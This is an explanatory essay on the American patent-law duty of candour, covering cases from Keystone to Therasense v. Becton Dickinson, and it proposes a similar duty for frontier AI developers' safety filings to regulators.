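# The duty of candour in patent prosecution as a model for honest safety filings by frontier AI developers

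## Why patent examiners depend on applicants, and the duty that follows

In American patent law, the duty of candour (spelled "candor" in American sources) requires the people handling a patent application to deal honestly with the Patent Office and disclose the material information they know. Information is material when it matters enough to the examiner's decision that omitting or misstating it counts in law. A court that finds a deliberate and material breach can declare the patent unenforceable, which means the patent still exists but no court will enforce it. The duty exists because the examiner has little time, hears only from the applicant, and cannot check much of what the applicant reports. Regulators who read AI developers' safety reports are in a comparable position, and a similar duty is one possible response.

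### Examination without an opponent

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention, generally for up to 20 years from the date of the application. Competitors who use the invention without permission risk a lawsuit, and buyers may pay higher prices because there is less competition. The law therefore grants patents only to inventions that meet certain conditions, and the United States Patent and Trademark Office (the Patent Office, or the Office) decides whether an application meets them.

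The two main parts of a patent application are the specification, which describes the invention and explains how to make and use it, and the claims, which define in numbered sentences what the owner may stop others from doing. A claim must cover something the law allows people to patent, which excludes laws of nature and abstract ideas. The invention must also be new and not obvious compared with the prior art, meaning earlier publications, products and patents, and the application must describe it clearly.

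Lawyers call the exchange between applicant and Office "patent prosecution". According to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for a Senate subcommittee, contractors first sort each application by technology so that it reaches an examiner with suitable training. The examiner reads it, searches earlier patents and scientific journals, and sends the applicant a first "office action" explaining which claims fail and why. The applicant can then amend the claims or argue that the examiner is wrong, and the examiner decides again. An applicant who loses can ask for another round or appeal to a board inside the Office.

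No opponent takes part in this process. A competitor who stands to lose from the patent would have good reason to look for an earlier product that could defeat the application, but competitors can generally challenge a patent only after it is granted, before the same board or in court. Until then, the examiner has to both look for objections and rule on them.

Examiners also have little time. GAO reported in April 2025 that they get an average of about 20 hours per application, and the search for prior art can take about half of that. The allowance depends on the examiner's seniority and the technology. One examiner might get 16.6 hours for an application about fishing lures and 27.7 hours for one about satellite communication, while a junior colleague might get 30.2 hours for the lures. The Office measures output in "counts" and gives 1.25 counts for a first office action but at most 0.5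 for later steps, so most of the credited time comes early. One examiner told GAO that a final rejection gets four hours, even when the applicant has rewritten every claim.

Patent examiners face a large backlog. The Office's director, Squires (2026), testified in March 2026 that the Office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025 and had 788,229 unexamined applications at the end of that year. By February 2026, the average wait for a first office action was 22.2 months. Turnover makes the work harder to staff. According to the USPTO's *Patent Stats* (2025), 39% of the examiners who joined in fiscal 2023 left within their first year.

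Examiners and the Office disagree about whether 20 hours is enough. GAO held focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners, and in most of the groups examiners said that they often do not finish a thorough search. Some thought that with more time they could find prior art closer to the invention. The body of patents to search also keeps growing. The Office had issued more than 12 million by 2024, up from just under 9 million at the start of 2015. According to MLex's *USPTO responds to GAO report, says pendency comes with trade-offs* (2025), the Office replied that examiners have enough time and that it must trade some quality for speed to keep waiting times down. Focus groups are weak evidence of how often searches fail, and the examiners in them had an interest in lighter targets. But the disagreement concerns only material that a search could find.

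### What only the applicant knows

Much of the information that bears on a patent is unpublished. The applicant knows how many times the experiment failed before the run that appears in the application, whether the company had already been selling the product, who really had the idea and when, and who drafted the expert's supporting statement. With luck and money, an outsider could find traces of some of these facts, but an examiner working at a desk will not, however many hours the Office allows.

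The facts of *Norton v. Curtiss* (1971) illustrate this dependence. The case was decided by the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals (C.C.P.A.), which heard appeals from the Patent Office until 1982. In May 1957, Lawrence Curtiss applied for a patent on thin glass fibres with a glass coating, which carry light and can form an image of, for example, the inside of a stomach. Plastic-coated fibres already existed, and the examiner thought that replacing the plastic with glass was obvious. Curtiss responded with an affidavit, a signed statement under oath, that long plastic-coated fibres were "entirely useless for transmitting light". The examiner was not persuaded. In October 1961, Curtiss and his attorney brought samples of both kinds to an interview so that the examiner could compare them directly, and after that the examiner allowed the claims.

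A rival applicant, Norton, later gained access to the file and grew suspicious. It emerged that Curtiss had earlier made a plastic-coated bundle about a metre long, which he had not shown to the examiner. In the draft of a 1956 talk he had called its contrast excellent, though he also reported that a fault in the resin had cut its transmission to a couple of per cent. The colleague who supplied the samples had written to him beforehand, worried that he could see no light coming through the plastic-coated ones. Curtiss's own attorneys then reported that when he measured the fibres his side had put into evidence as the ones from the interview, the "glass-coated" sample had no coating and the core of the plastic-coated one was the wrong glass.

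The Office's board thought the comparison deplorable and unfair, but it believed Curtiss was honest and found no fraud. Even if Curtiss was honest, the examiner depended on him for the facts. The examiner had looked at the fibres himself but could not have known what they were made of, or that a better plastic-coated bundle existed.

The C.C.P.A. reasoned that the Office has a heavy load, limited time and no testing facilities, so "it must rely on applicants for many of the facts". The court concluded that dealings between applicants and the Office are not adversarial and that the standards of ordinary litigation are too low for them. It also adopted the rule that an applicant who submits a comparison thereby represents that it fairly includes the closest prior art the applicant knows of, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. A comparison that leaves out that art can therefore mislead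 even if every figure in it is correct.

AI regulators depend on developers in the same way that patent examiners depend on applicants. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It runs evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or whether it deceives its users. When it releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on those evaluations and on the safeguards it has added. It may also publish a safety framework, which is its plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Some laws now require developers to publish such documents or send them to a regulator, and this report calls any document produced to meet such a requirement a "safety filing". The developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. An official can judge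 whether the report is consistent but has little means of knowing whether the developer left out another test that went badly. Could the law impose a duty on developers like the one that patent applicants owe, and if so, which parts of that duty could apply to safety filings?

### The three Supreme Court cases

The duty of candour grew from an old maxim of equity, the branch of law under which judges grant discretionary remedies such as injunctions. Under that maxim, whoever asks such a court for help "must come with clean hands". Between 1933 and 1945 the Supreme Court applied the maxim to three patent owners, and gradually shifted its focus from what an owner owes the court to what an applicant owes the Patent Office.

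The patent owner in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Keystone Driller Co. v. General Excavator Co.* (1933) made ditching machinery. Its secretary and general manager, Downie, applied in June 1921 for a patent on an improved digging scoop. The winter before, he had learned that Bernard Clutter might already have used such a device at Joplin, Missouri. An earlier use can destroy an invention's claim to be new. After the patent issued, the company prepared to sue a competitor, Byers, and was advised that the Joplin use cast doubt on the patent. Downie then paid Clutter, who in return signed an affidavit Downie had drafted, describing his use as an abandoned experiment. Clutter also agreed to keep the details secret and to suppress the evidence as far as he could.

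In January 1929 a court that knew nothing of the bargain found the patents in the Byers case valid and infringed. Nine days later the company sued two more competitors, General Excavator and Osgood, and used its victory over Byers to ask for immediate injunctions. The new defendants questioned Clutter under oath, found his answers odd, questioned him again and eventually forced the company to reveal the deal. The trial judge called Downie's conduct highly reprehensible but let the suits continue because the company had suppressed nothing in these cases. The appeals court ordered their dismissal, and the Supreme Court agreed. The bribe concerned only one of the five patents in the suits, but the Court threw out the claims on all five because the devices were parts of the same machine and the company had used the tainted Byers judgment to support its position.

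The U.S. Supreme Court also limited the rule in *Keystone* to misconduct with an "immediate and necessary relation" to the help that the litigant wants from the court, so general bad character is not enough. The decision rested on deceit of a court. Downie had also kept the Joplin use from the Patent Office, as the Federal Circuit, which now hears patent appeals, noted in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011), but the justices did not base their decision on that omission.

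*Hazel-Atlas Glass Co. v. Hartford-Empire Co.* (1944) concerned deception of the Patent Office itself. In 1926 Hartford-Empire was seeking a patent on a glass-making machine and faced, in words the Federal Circuit later quoted from the opinion, "apparently insurmountable Patent Office opposition". Hartford-Empire's side wrote an article praising the machine as a remarkable advance and arranged for William Clarke, the president of a glass workers' union, to sign it as his own. After a trade journal printed the article, Hartford's lawyers gave it to the Office as the testimony of a "reluctant witness", since a union leader would not be expected to welcome a machine that put his members out of work. The Office then granted the patent.

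Hartford sued Hazel-Atlas for infringement and lost at trial. On appeal its lawyers pointed to the Clarke article, and the appeals court reversed and held the patent valid and infringed. Hazel-Atlas sent investigators to Clarke, who insisted he had written the piece himself. Hazel-Atlas then settled, and Hartford afterwards paid Clarke $8,000. The truth came out about a decade later, in a government suit against Hartford. Hazel-Atlas asked the appeals court to undo its judgment, and the court refused, partly because nobody had shown the article's factual statements were false.

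The Supreme Court reversed, setting aside the judgment against Hazel-Atlas and restoring the original ruling in its favour. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, reasoned that even if the article was true, Hartford should have presented it as a brief prepared by its own people on its behalf. Four justices dissented over procedure, though none defended the conduct. Hartford had falsified the article's source by passing off its own account of glass-making machinery as a union president's, which carried a different weight from one by the machine's owner. The case is therefore an early example of deception without any false technical claim.

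Unlike these two patent owners, who had fabricated evidence, the owner in *Precision Instrument Manufacturing Co. v. Automotive Maintenance Machinery Co.* (1945) was at first the victim of someone else's lie. Automotive made torque wrenches that its employee Zimmerman had developed. Another employee, Thomasma, secretly passed information to an outsider named Larson, who applied for a patent on a similar wrench in October 1938. Patents then went to whoever had invented first, so the Office opened an "interference", a proceeding to decide whether that was Larson or Zimmerman. Larson gave false dates that put his work one to three years ahead of Zimmerman's application, and he and eight witnesses testified in support of his story.

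Automotive's attorney, Fidler, suspected the truth almost at once and hired investigators. Thomasma then confessed to him and swore to an 83-page statement. Fidler considered going to the Patent Office or the district attorney, but an outside lawyer told him the evidence was too thin to prove perjury. When his own side confronted him in private, Larson admitted that "my testimony is false, and the whole case is false". His lawyer withdrew, and Automotive learned of the withdrawal. In December 1940 the parties settled. Larson conceded that Zimmerman had been first and handed his application to Automotive, and everyone promised to accept the validity of any patents that followed. Automotive obtained patents on both applications, told the Office nothing about the perjury, and later sued Precision and others under them.

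The U.S. Supreme Court restored the trial judge's dismissal of the suits. It held that applicants and parties before the Office have an "uncompromising duty" to tell the Office whatever they know that points to fraud or unfair dealing behind the applications at issue. Neither doubts about the proof nor a lawyer's advice excuses silence, because the Office is supposed to weigh the evidence itself. The justices based this duty on the public's interest. A patent is an exception to the general rule against monopolies, so a private settlement between two wrench makers also affects everyone who might want to make or buy wrenches.

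*Precision Instrument* went further than the earlier decisions because it held that applicants owed the duty directly to the Office, and that the duty covered another person's wrongdoing that the applicant had merely found out about. Two justices were unconvinced. Justice Roberts thought the case depended on its own facts and settled no law, and Justice Jackson would have upheld the appeals court, which had seen no duty to report an uncorroborated story. Jackson's objection has some force, since a duty to report suspicions can turn into a duty to spread accusations. But Automotive was in a poor position to raise it, because it had believed the accusation and then acquired the application it concerned.

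### Why the Office must trust practitioners

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the Clarke article again in *Kingsland v. Dorsey* (1949), a case about professional discipline. The Patent Office had barred four of the lawyers involved from practising before it, and one of them, Dorsey, challenged the order. The Court upheld it in a short unsigned opinion, adopting the statement of the Office's disciplinary committee that the relationship of attorneys to the Office "requires the highest degree of candor and good faith" because the Office has to rely on their integrity.

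Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Frankfurter, wrote a dissent far longer than the opinion. Dorsey was eighty and had practised for fifty-nine years with an unblemished record. He had commented on a few details of a draft, then submitted the article knowing that a Hartford employee had written it. Nobody claimed that any statement in the article was false, or that Clarke did not believe all of it. The $8,000 payment counted heavily against Dorsey, although he had no part in it. Jackson also partly blamed the Office, which had accepted a magazine article when it could have required sworn evidence under penalty of perjury.

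That last criticism bears on the whole argument from dependence, because an agency that relies on trust may have chosen to do so when it could demand better proof. But Jackson's own reasoning shows how little an oath would have helped here. He observed that lawyers routinely draft affidavits for witnesses to sign, and that the usual affidavit does not disclose this. Clarke could have sworn to the article sincerely, and the examiner would still have taken it for the independent view of a union man. A penalty for false statements covers what the filer asserts, but does much less about what the filer leaves the reader to assume. A duty of candour covers that as well.

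### Rule 56 in outline

The Patent Office set out the duty in 37 C.F.R. § 1.56, which patent lawyers call Rule 56, and has changed the standard more than once. As the Federal Circuit recounted, the 1949 version dealt with fraud, and the 1977 version applied to information where there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable examiner would consider it important. The present definition dates from 1992.

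The eCFR's *Duty to disclose information material to patentability*, as in force in June 2026, opens with the statement that a patent by its nature affects the public interest, taken almost word for word from *Precision Instrument*. It then places "a duty of candor and good faith in dealing with the Office" on each individual associated with an application, a group that includes inventors, attorneys and some others. This general duty includes a specific duty to disclose all information that the individual knows to be material to whether the Office should grant the patent.

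Under the rule, information is material if it adds something to what the Office already has and meets either of two tests. The first is that the information establishes, alone or with other information, a prima facie case against a claim, meaning that the examiner would have to reject the claim if the applicant offered nothing in reply. An old catalogue that describes the same device would meet this test. The second is that the information contradicts a position the applicant takes in arguing for the patent. If an applicant argues that plastic-coated fibres cannot carry light over any distance but has one that can, that fibre is material. Each new argument can therefore make further facts material.

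The rule covers only what people know. It imposes no general duty to search for more, although the Office "encourages" applicants to check the search reports of foreign patent offices and the closest earlier work they are aware of. The duty applies to each claim while it is pending, so an applicant who drops a claim need not submit information that mattered only to that claim. Applicants meet the duty mainly by listing documents in an information disclosure statement, and they need add nothing once the Office has the material information, whether they supplied it or the examiner found it. The Office will not grant a patent on an application in which someone practised or attempted fraud, or violated the duty of disclosure through bad faith or intentional misconduct.

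An examiner who does not know of a breach cannot apply that prohibition, so most of the law has come from courts reviewing patents the Office had already granted. Since 2011 the Federal Circuit has declined to adopt the rule's definition of materiality. It has generally required proof that the Office would have refused a claim had it known the truth, and that the applicant specifically intended to deceive the Office.

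### Fraud, unclean hands and the duty to describe

A breach that meets the courts' test is called inequitable conduct. It overlaps with some older and broader ideas, and people often use the terms loosely.

Common-law fraud is a wrong for which the victim can sue. According to the C.C.P.A., the victim must prove that the defendant misrepresented a material fact, either intending to deceive or being so reckless that the law treats it as intent, and that the victim justifiably relied on the misrepresentation and was injured by it. Inequitable conduct is mainly a defence. A company sued for infringement raises it to show that the court should not enforce the patent, and need not show that the deceit harmed the company. The court in *Norton* accepted that judges were already refusing to enforce patents over conduct that fell short of fraud in the strict sense, and it approved because the Office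 has to trust applicants.

The C.C.P.A. gave a further reason, about what counts as material. If the law punished only lies that concealed a fatal flaw in the patent, a finding of deceit would add little, because a patent with such a flaw is probably invalid anyway. The court therefore wanted judges to ask what had actually influenced the examiner, even where the invention objectively deserved a patent. The Federal Circuit has since brought inequitable conduct much closer to fraud by tightening the requirements for materiality and intent. The two still differ in who invokes them and what that party must show about harm.

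Inequitable conduct grew out of the doctrine of unclean hands, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Unclean hands can apply to any unconscionable act closely connected with the relief that a party seeks, including bribing a witness after the Office has granted the patent. As the Federal Circuit acknowledged, the three founding Supreme Court cases set no standard of materiality. The remedy for unclean hands is narrower, because it ends the lawsuit, while a finding of inequitable conduct makes the patent unenforceable against anyone. In *Keystone*, for example, the appeals court ordered dismissal without prejudice, which left the owner free in principle to sue again. Inequitable conduct also came to include plain non-disclosure, which was not enough by itself in any of the three founding cases. Courts can still apply unclean hands to misconduct as bad as Downie's or Hartford's.

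The duty of candour is separate from the requirement to describe the invention. Section 112 of the patent statute requires the applicant to explain the invention fully and clearly enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The public gets this explanation in exchange for the patent, and anyone may follow it once the patent expires. Intent is irrelevant to this requirement, so an honest applicant who explains badly still fails it, and the examiner can usually see the failure by reading the application. The duty of candour concerns facts outside the application. Curtiss could have given perfect instructions for coating a glass fibre with glass while seriously misleading the examiner about how well plastic worked.

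The same distinction applies to safety filings by AI developers. A law that lists the topics a system card must cover works like section 112, and an official can check compliance by reading the card. But a developer could cover every topic on the list and still leave out an evaluation that its model failed.

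## Therasense v. Becton Dickinson: withheld briefs, a misleading declaration and a reversed position

*Therasense v. Becton Dickinson*, which set the present American test for inequitable conduct, concerned disposable strips for measuring blood sugar. The owners of a patent told the European Patent Office that a sentence in it meant one thing, and later told an American examiner that it meant the opposite. They supported the second reading with a scientist's signed declaration and withheld the European briefs that contradicted it. The trial judge found inequitable conduct in 2008. An appeals court then made the test much stricter and sent the case back, and in 2012 the judge found inequitable conduct again.

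### The sentence about the membrane

A person with diabetes puts a drop of blood on a test strip and reads their glucose level from a meter. As the Federal Circuit explained, glucose in the blood reacts with an enzyme on the strip and gives up electrons. A chemical called a mediator carries the electrons to an electrode, producing a current, and the meter calculates the glucose level from it.

Many early sensors had a membrane over the electrode, and these membranes served two purposes. A diffusion-limiting membrane slowed the flow of glucose, because the mediators of the time could not handle a fast flow. A protective membrane let glucose through but kept out red blood cells, which can stick to the electrode and spoil the reading. Abbott Laboratories, which came to own the patents, later based its defence on this difference.

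Judge William Alsup, who tried the case in the federal court for northern California, traced the patents' history in his 2008 findings. Researchers at Oxford and Cranfield, working with a new company called Genetics International, applied in 1981 for a patent on a sensor with a faster mediator. The faster mediator shortened the test, so red cells had less time to foul the electrode and there was less need for a membrane. The inventors wrote: "Optionally, but preferably when being used on live blood, a protective membrane surrounds" the chemical layers on the electrode. Live blood is blood inside the body, where an implanted sensor would work. A test strip takes a drop of whole blood, meaning blood with all its components, after it has left the body. On an ordinary reading, a membrane was preferable for implants and optional for strips.

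In 1984 the company, later renamed MediSense, applied for another patent, on a single-use strip, with nearly the same inventors. The examiner, David Shay, rejected the application's claims twelve times. In eleven of those rejections he relied on the earlier patent or its European counterpart, which counted as prior art even though the same company owned it.

Abbott bought MediSense in 1996 and gave the application to Lawrence Pope, one of its in-house patent attorneys. Pope held brainstorming sessions with Gordon Sanghera, MediSense's director of research and development, and other technical staff, but not with the inventors. They came up with the argument, which nobody had made in thirteen years, that the application disclosed a strip that could test whole blood without a membrane. The application mentioned membranes only twice and did not suggest that leaving one out was an invention. Judge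 Alsup accepted that inventors can overlook an invention in their own document. The "optionally, but preferably" sentence in the earlier patent was a bigger problem. If it meant that the membrane was optional, a strip without one was hardly new.

### What MediSense told the European Patent Office

MediSense had already argued about that sentence in Europe, where its case depended on the membrane being optional. In 1993 the European Patent Office revoked the counterpart of the earlier patent after a third party cited a German document (D1) that described an electrode behind a diffusion-limiting membrane. MediSense appealed and tried to show how its own sensor differed.

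In its brief of 12 January 1994, MediSense quoted the sentence, set apart from the surrounding text, and described the protective membrane as "optionally utilized". It explained that this membrane was for safety, to stop particles coming off the sensor during use, and did not control the flow of glucose. In the same brief, MediSense wrote that its claimed invention "not only does not require a membrane but must not have a membrane". Taken literally, this would rule out the protective membrane included in one of the company's own claims, so the remark makes sense only as a statement about membranes of the D1 type.

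The brief of 23 May 1995 is harder to explain in that way. MediSense quoted the sentence again and submitted "that this disclosure is unequivocally clear." It then wrote that the protective membrane "is optional, however, it is preferred when used on live blood", where it keeps red cells away from the electrode. The company discussed how glucose passes through the membrane only after that, beginning with the word "Furthermore".

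According to Judge Alsup's 2012 order, the company argued at the European hearing that under its patent either the membrane let glucose through "or you had no membrane at all". The European appeal board agreed that the main claim covered electrodes with and without protective membranes, citing the disputed sentence, and MediSense got its patent back. Sanghera had helped develop these arguments and attended the June 1995 hearing.

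### What Abbott told the American examiner

Pope put the no-membrane argument to Shay at an interview on 4 November 1997, and they discussed the sentence. Shay noted that the earlier patent appeared to require a membrane for whole blood, and pointed to an example in which the inventors had used one to test blood. He agreed that an affidavit or other evidence could overcome the sentence if it showed that people at the time considered a membrane essential.

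This agreement changed what the examiner had to decide. Shay could read a patent and discount a lawyer's interpretation of it, but he could not find out what specialists had believed in 1983 or whether the applicant held contrary evidence. Judge Alsup described him as "unable to fend for himself" on such questions.

Pope drafted a declaration, which Sanghera signed, stating that Sanghera was "confident" that specialists in 1983 would have thought a protective membrane necessary for whole blood. He was therefore "sure" that they would not have read the disputed sentence to mean that a membrane was optional or merely preferred. His only outside support was a later patent by an inventor named Nankai, who had used a filter layer with blood but not with serum, the fluid left when the cells are removed. Judge Alsup conceded that this helped Abbott a little, though Nankai had not mentioned the disputed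 sentence and may never have seen it.

Sanghera had not been a specialist in the field in 1983. The rules did not require him to have been one, but he did not consult anyone who had. He never asked Allen Hill, an inventor on both patents, what the sentence meant, although he had once worked for Hill at Oxford and was still on good terms with him.

Pope filed the declaration on 3 December 1997 with his written remarks. He argued that a specialist would have read "optionally, but preferably" as "mere patent phraseology" and not as technical advice. He added that neither the earlier patent nor any other prior art on file contained a "teaching or suggestion" of unprotected electrodes for whole blood. Shay allowed the claims. The patent issued on 13 October 1998, and that same day Abbott sued a competitor, LifeScan, for infringing it.

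Shay never saw the 1994 and 1995 briefs. Sanghera had given them to Pope, who read them, and the two men decided together not to submit them. Abbott conceded that this was deliberate, but argued that they had no duty to disclose the briefs and had not meant to deceive anyone.

### The 2008 trial

The lawsuit began in 2004, when Becton Dickinson, which sold a rival strip, asked a court to declare that it did not infringe two of Abbott's patents. Abbott countersued over those two and the strip patent. It also sued Becton's supplier, Nova Biomedical, and later Bayer. Judge Alsup tried the validity and enforceability of the strip patent without a jury in May and June 2008.

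He first held four of the patent's claims invalid as obvious. In his view, specialists understood "optionally" and "preferably" as everyone else did. He added that even if they had all believed a membrane was necessary, removing a part and losing its function is not an invention, any more than taking the eraser off a pencil is.

The judge applied the law of inequitable conduct as it then stood. Under that law, as under Rule 56, information could be material because it was inconsistent with a position the applicant took. Abbott argued that the briefs added nothing because the examiner already had the sentence. The judge replied that the question had become how specialists would have understood the sentence, and that nothing else on file came close to the briefs on that point. Abbott also argued that MediSense could have won in Europe on the difference between the two kinds of membrane alone.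 The judge answered that this might be true, but that MediSense had made the other argument as well.

The finding on intent depended heavily on the witnesses. At Pope's deposition, Abbott's lawyers had insisted three times that he would not testify in person at trial, and had relied on this when telling him not to answer questions. The judge let him testify anyway because the accusation was so serious. Pope said he had taken "unequivocally clear" to refer only to the last six words of the sentence, which concerned water and glucose. He also said he read "optionally, but preferably" as a patent drafter's overblown way of writing "optionally, but always". The judge did not believe either explanation.

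Sanghera was neither an inventor nor the attorney, so Rule 56 allowed him to meet his duty by giving what he knew to one of them. He had given Pope the briefs, which would ordinarily have been enough, but he had also made sworn statements to the Office himself. Judge Alsup held that a declarant who swears to something materially misleading is not excused by having told the lawyer why it was misleading. Sanghera also testified that he had taken part in the decision to withhold the briefs and had thought them irrelevant.

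Judge Alsup was wary of this defence, calling it "a knee-jerk and often-abused response" by companies accused of infringement. He thought judges should insist on the full standard of proof, but found that Abbott's opponents had met it and held the whole patent unenforceable.

### A divided appeal panel

In January 2010, three Federal Circuit judges in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Co.* agreed that the four claims were obvious but split two to one on inequitable conduct.

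Judge Dyk, writing for the majority, relied on what the witnesses had admitted. Pope had accepted that in normal English "unequivocally clear" referred to the whole preceding sentence. Sanghera could not recall ever using "optional" or "preferable" in his scientific work to describe something that was required. Irving Higgins, one of the inventors, had testified that Sanghera's statements about whole blood were "wrong".

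Abbott had a respectable legal argument, because earlier decisions had left applicants free to argue for a favourable reading of the prior art, since an examiner can check the document and disagree. Dyk answered that no applicant in those cases had withheld a contrary argument made to another authority. Sanghera's declaration also went beyond argument, because he had made a factual claim about what specialists believed.

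Judge Linn dissented, arguing that the briefs could be read innocently. The sensor in the earlier patent could also test interstitial fluid, which lies between the cells of the skin and contains no red cells that could foul an electrode. "Optionally" could therefore refer to that fluid and "preferably" to blood. The European briefs had only repeated the patent's own word, "preferably", and had never said that a sensor could work in blood without a membrane. Their point about keeping red cells off the electrode helped Pope. In any case, Linn argued, intent depended on whether the two men could plausibly have believed the briefs immaterial, and they had given detailed reasons for believing so.

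Linn's reading explains "preferably" better than it explains "unequivocally clear". A company that called a sentence clear in one patent office cannot easily dismiss it as drafting habit in another. Dyk also pointed out that Abbott had never offered Linn's explanation, and that a court should judge the two men by what they said they had believed. Still, Linn was an experienced patent judge, and he found nothing in the same pages that had to be deceit. Much therefore depended on what a court should do when the evidence allows more than one inference.

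### The test the full court adopted

On 26 April 2010, three months after the panel's ruling, the full Federal Circuit set the judgment aside and agreed to rehear the case (*Therasense Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Co*, 2010). It ruled on 25 May 2011. Chief Judge Rader wrote the main opinion, and five judges joined all of it. Judge O'Malley joined only the part on intent, and four judges dissented, mainly because they wanted to keep Rule 56's definition of materiality. The strict rule on materiality therefore passed by six votes to five.

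The Federal Circuit held that a company accused of infringement must separately prove materiality and intent, each by clear and convincing evidence. That standard is higher than the "more likely than not" test used in most civil cases but lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

The test is generally but-for materiality, under which an undisclosed document is material if the Office would not have allowed a claim had it known of the document. The court applies the Office's own rules to decide this. Examiners read claims as broadly as is reasonable and need only find it more likely than not that a claim fails, whereas a court needs clear and convincing evidence to invalidate a claim after grant. A document may therefore be material even if it would not invalidate the claim in court.

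The court made one exception, for "affirmative acts of egregious misconduct" by the patent owner, such as filing an "unmistakably false affidavit". These acts count as material whether or not they changed the result. Rader reasoned that people seldom go to great lengths to deceive the Office unless they think the falsehood will matter. The exception preserves part of the older law on unclean hands and would cover a scheme like the one in *Hazel-Atlas*. It does not cover merely failing to disclose prior art or to mention it in an affidavit.

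Intent means specific intent to deceive. If the applicant is accused of withholding something, the challenger must show that the applicant knew of it, knew that it was material, and deliberately decided to withhold it. Even gross carelessness is not enough, nor is proof that the applicant should have known. A court may infer intent from circumstances, because people rarely admit to deceit, but deceit must be "the single most reasonable inference able to be drawn from the evidence". If an innocent inference is also reasonable, the challenger has not proved intent. The patent owner need not explain anything until the challenger has proved a threshold level of intent, and the lack of a good explanation does not by itself prove deceit.

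Courts had previously let strong proof of materiality make up for weak proof of intent. The Federal Circuit abolished this sliding scale and barred judges from inferring intent from materiality alone. A challenger who proves both elements must still persuade the judge that, on a fair view of the whole case, the conduct is serious enough to justify making the entire patent unenforceable.

### Why the majority tightened the law

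Rader's main complaint was that the defence had become a routine tactic. An accused infringer who pleaded it could demand documents about the patent owner's conduct before filing and have the attorney who had obtained the patent removed from the owner's legal team. The charge also put that attorney's reputation at stake, which made settlement harder, and drew attention away from whether the patent was valid and infringed.

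The severity of the penalty made the tactic attractive. Most defects affect only particular claims, but inequitable conduct over a single claim makes the whole patent unenforceable. The owner cannot fix this by asking the Office to correct or re-examine the patent, and the finding can make related patents unenforceable too. It can also lead to antitrust claims, an order to pay the other side's legal fees, and the loss of confidentiality for communications with lawyers. Rader called the remedy the "atomic bomb" of patent law, a phrase from one of his earlier dissents.

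Fear of the penalty had also led patent attorneys to send examiners masses of documents, most of them of little value, without saying which ones mattered. This made the important documents harder to find, even though the rule was meant to inform examiners. The government told the court that the volume of documents took up examiners' time and added to the backlog.

The court had tried a milder remedy in 1988, when it held in *Kingsdown Medical Consultants v. Hollister* that gross negligence alone did not justify finding an intent to deceive. According to the majority, that ruling had reduced neither the number of accusations nor the number of marginal documents applicants filed, so in 2011 the judges raised the standard for materiality as well.

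The majority also argued that an applicant who would have received the patent anyway gains nothing by the misconduct, so destroying the patent is unfair and disproportionate. They cited *Corona Cord Tire Co. v. Dovan Chemical Corp.* (1928), in which a patent owner had falsely sworn that the invention had been used to make rubber goods when it had produced only test slabs. The Supreme Court left the presumption of validity in place because the Office did not need the false statement to grant the patent. The C.C.P.A. had taken nearly the opposite view in *Norton*, where it wanted courts to ask what had actually influenced the examiner. Under the majority's approach, an applicant can deliberately mislead an examiner and keep the patent if an honest account would also have succeeded, unless the conduct is bad enough to fall under the exception.

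But-for materiality also depends on an official's decision that could have gone the other way. If a developer makes a safety filing without seeking approval, a court would have no decision to apply the test to.

### The same finding on remand

The full court left the obviousness ruling in place but set aside the finding of inequitable conduct. Judge Alsup had used Rule 56's definition of materiality, had written that Pope "knew or should have known" the briefs mattered, and had counted the lack of a good explanation against Abbott. The parties argued the questions again on the 2008 evidence, without new witnesses. On 27 March 2012, Judge Alsup again held the patent unenforceable.

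Judge Alsup first had to decide what Shay, the examiner, would have done with the briefs. Courts cannot make examiners testify about their reasoning, so Abbott argued that the record did not show what he would have done. The judge replied that judges routinely estimate what would have happened in different circumstances. Shay had rejected the application for thirteen years, had raised the sentence himself, and had given way only after receiving sworn evidence about how specialists would read it. The briefs would have shown him that the patent's owner had itself argued for the plain meaning, and the judge was satisfied that Shay would have kept rejecting the claims.

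Judge Alsup then had to decide whether Pope and Sanghera had known this. Abbott could have submitted the briefs with an argument explaining them away, and the 2011 opinion did not settle whether a court should consider such a hypothetical argument. Judge Alsup decided that it should not. The appeals court had told him to consider the actual briefs and the actual submissions, and Rule 56 likewise excludes later rebuttal from the test of whether a document defeats a claim. Assuming an explanation would also force the challenger to disprove it before the applicant had to give one. He found that both men knew the briefs, taken alone, would have led to a rejection.

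On intent, the judge withdrew the phrase "should have known" with an apology and reaffirmed everything else. The two men knew that the sentence was the last obstacle and that MediSense had called it unequivocally clear. They were in a hurry to get claims they could use against competitors, and Sanghera had not asked Hill the obvious question of whether the sentence disclosed a sensor without a membrane for whole blood. Hill later testified that it did. Abbott said the two men had thought the European argument concerned only diffusion-limiting membranes, but no document from the time recorded that reasoning, which first appeared in the litigation. The judge concluded that they withheld the briefs "precisely because they knew the briefs could not be explained away".

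He also thought the new test left a gap, because it lets an applicant deliberately withhold a document that contradicts what they are telling the examiner, provided they do not know that it would lead to a rejection. This is so even if the applicant expects that hiding the document will help, or that the examiner would have doubts on seeing it. Few cases will offer evidence as good as the evidence against Abbott, where the withheld documents dealt with the very sentence on which the examiner's decision depended.

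In May 2012 Judge Alsup reinstated an award of $5,949,050 in legal fees to Becton and Nova, first made in 2009. Abbott paid it that December. Becton and Nova sought more, including the cost of the appeals, but the Federal Circuit refused in March 2014, partly because Abbott had won in 2011. The obviousness ruling had already invalidated the four claims, so in practice the finding of deceit added the fee award and the loss of the rest of the patent.

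### What each act contributed

Abbott breached its duty by withholding the briefs. The court found them material because they would have changed Shay's mind, and the decision to withhold them was the deliberate act that the intent test requires. If Abbott had filed them with the declaration and argued that they concerned a different membrane, Shay could have weighed that argument, and the court would have had no concealment to punish.

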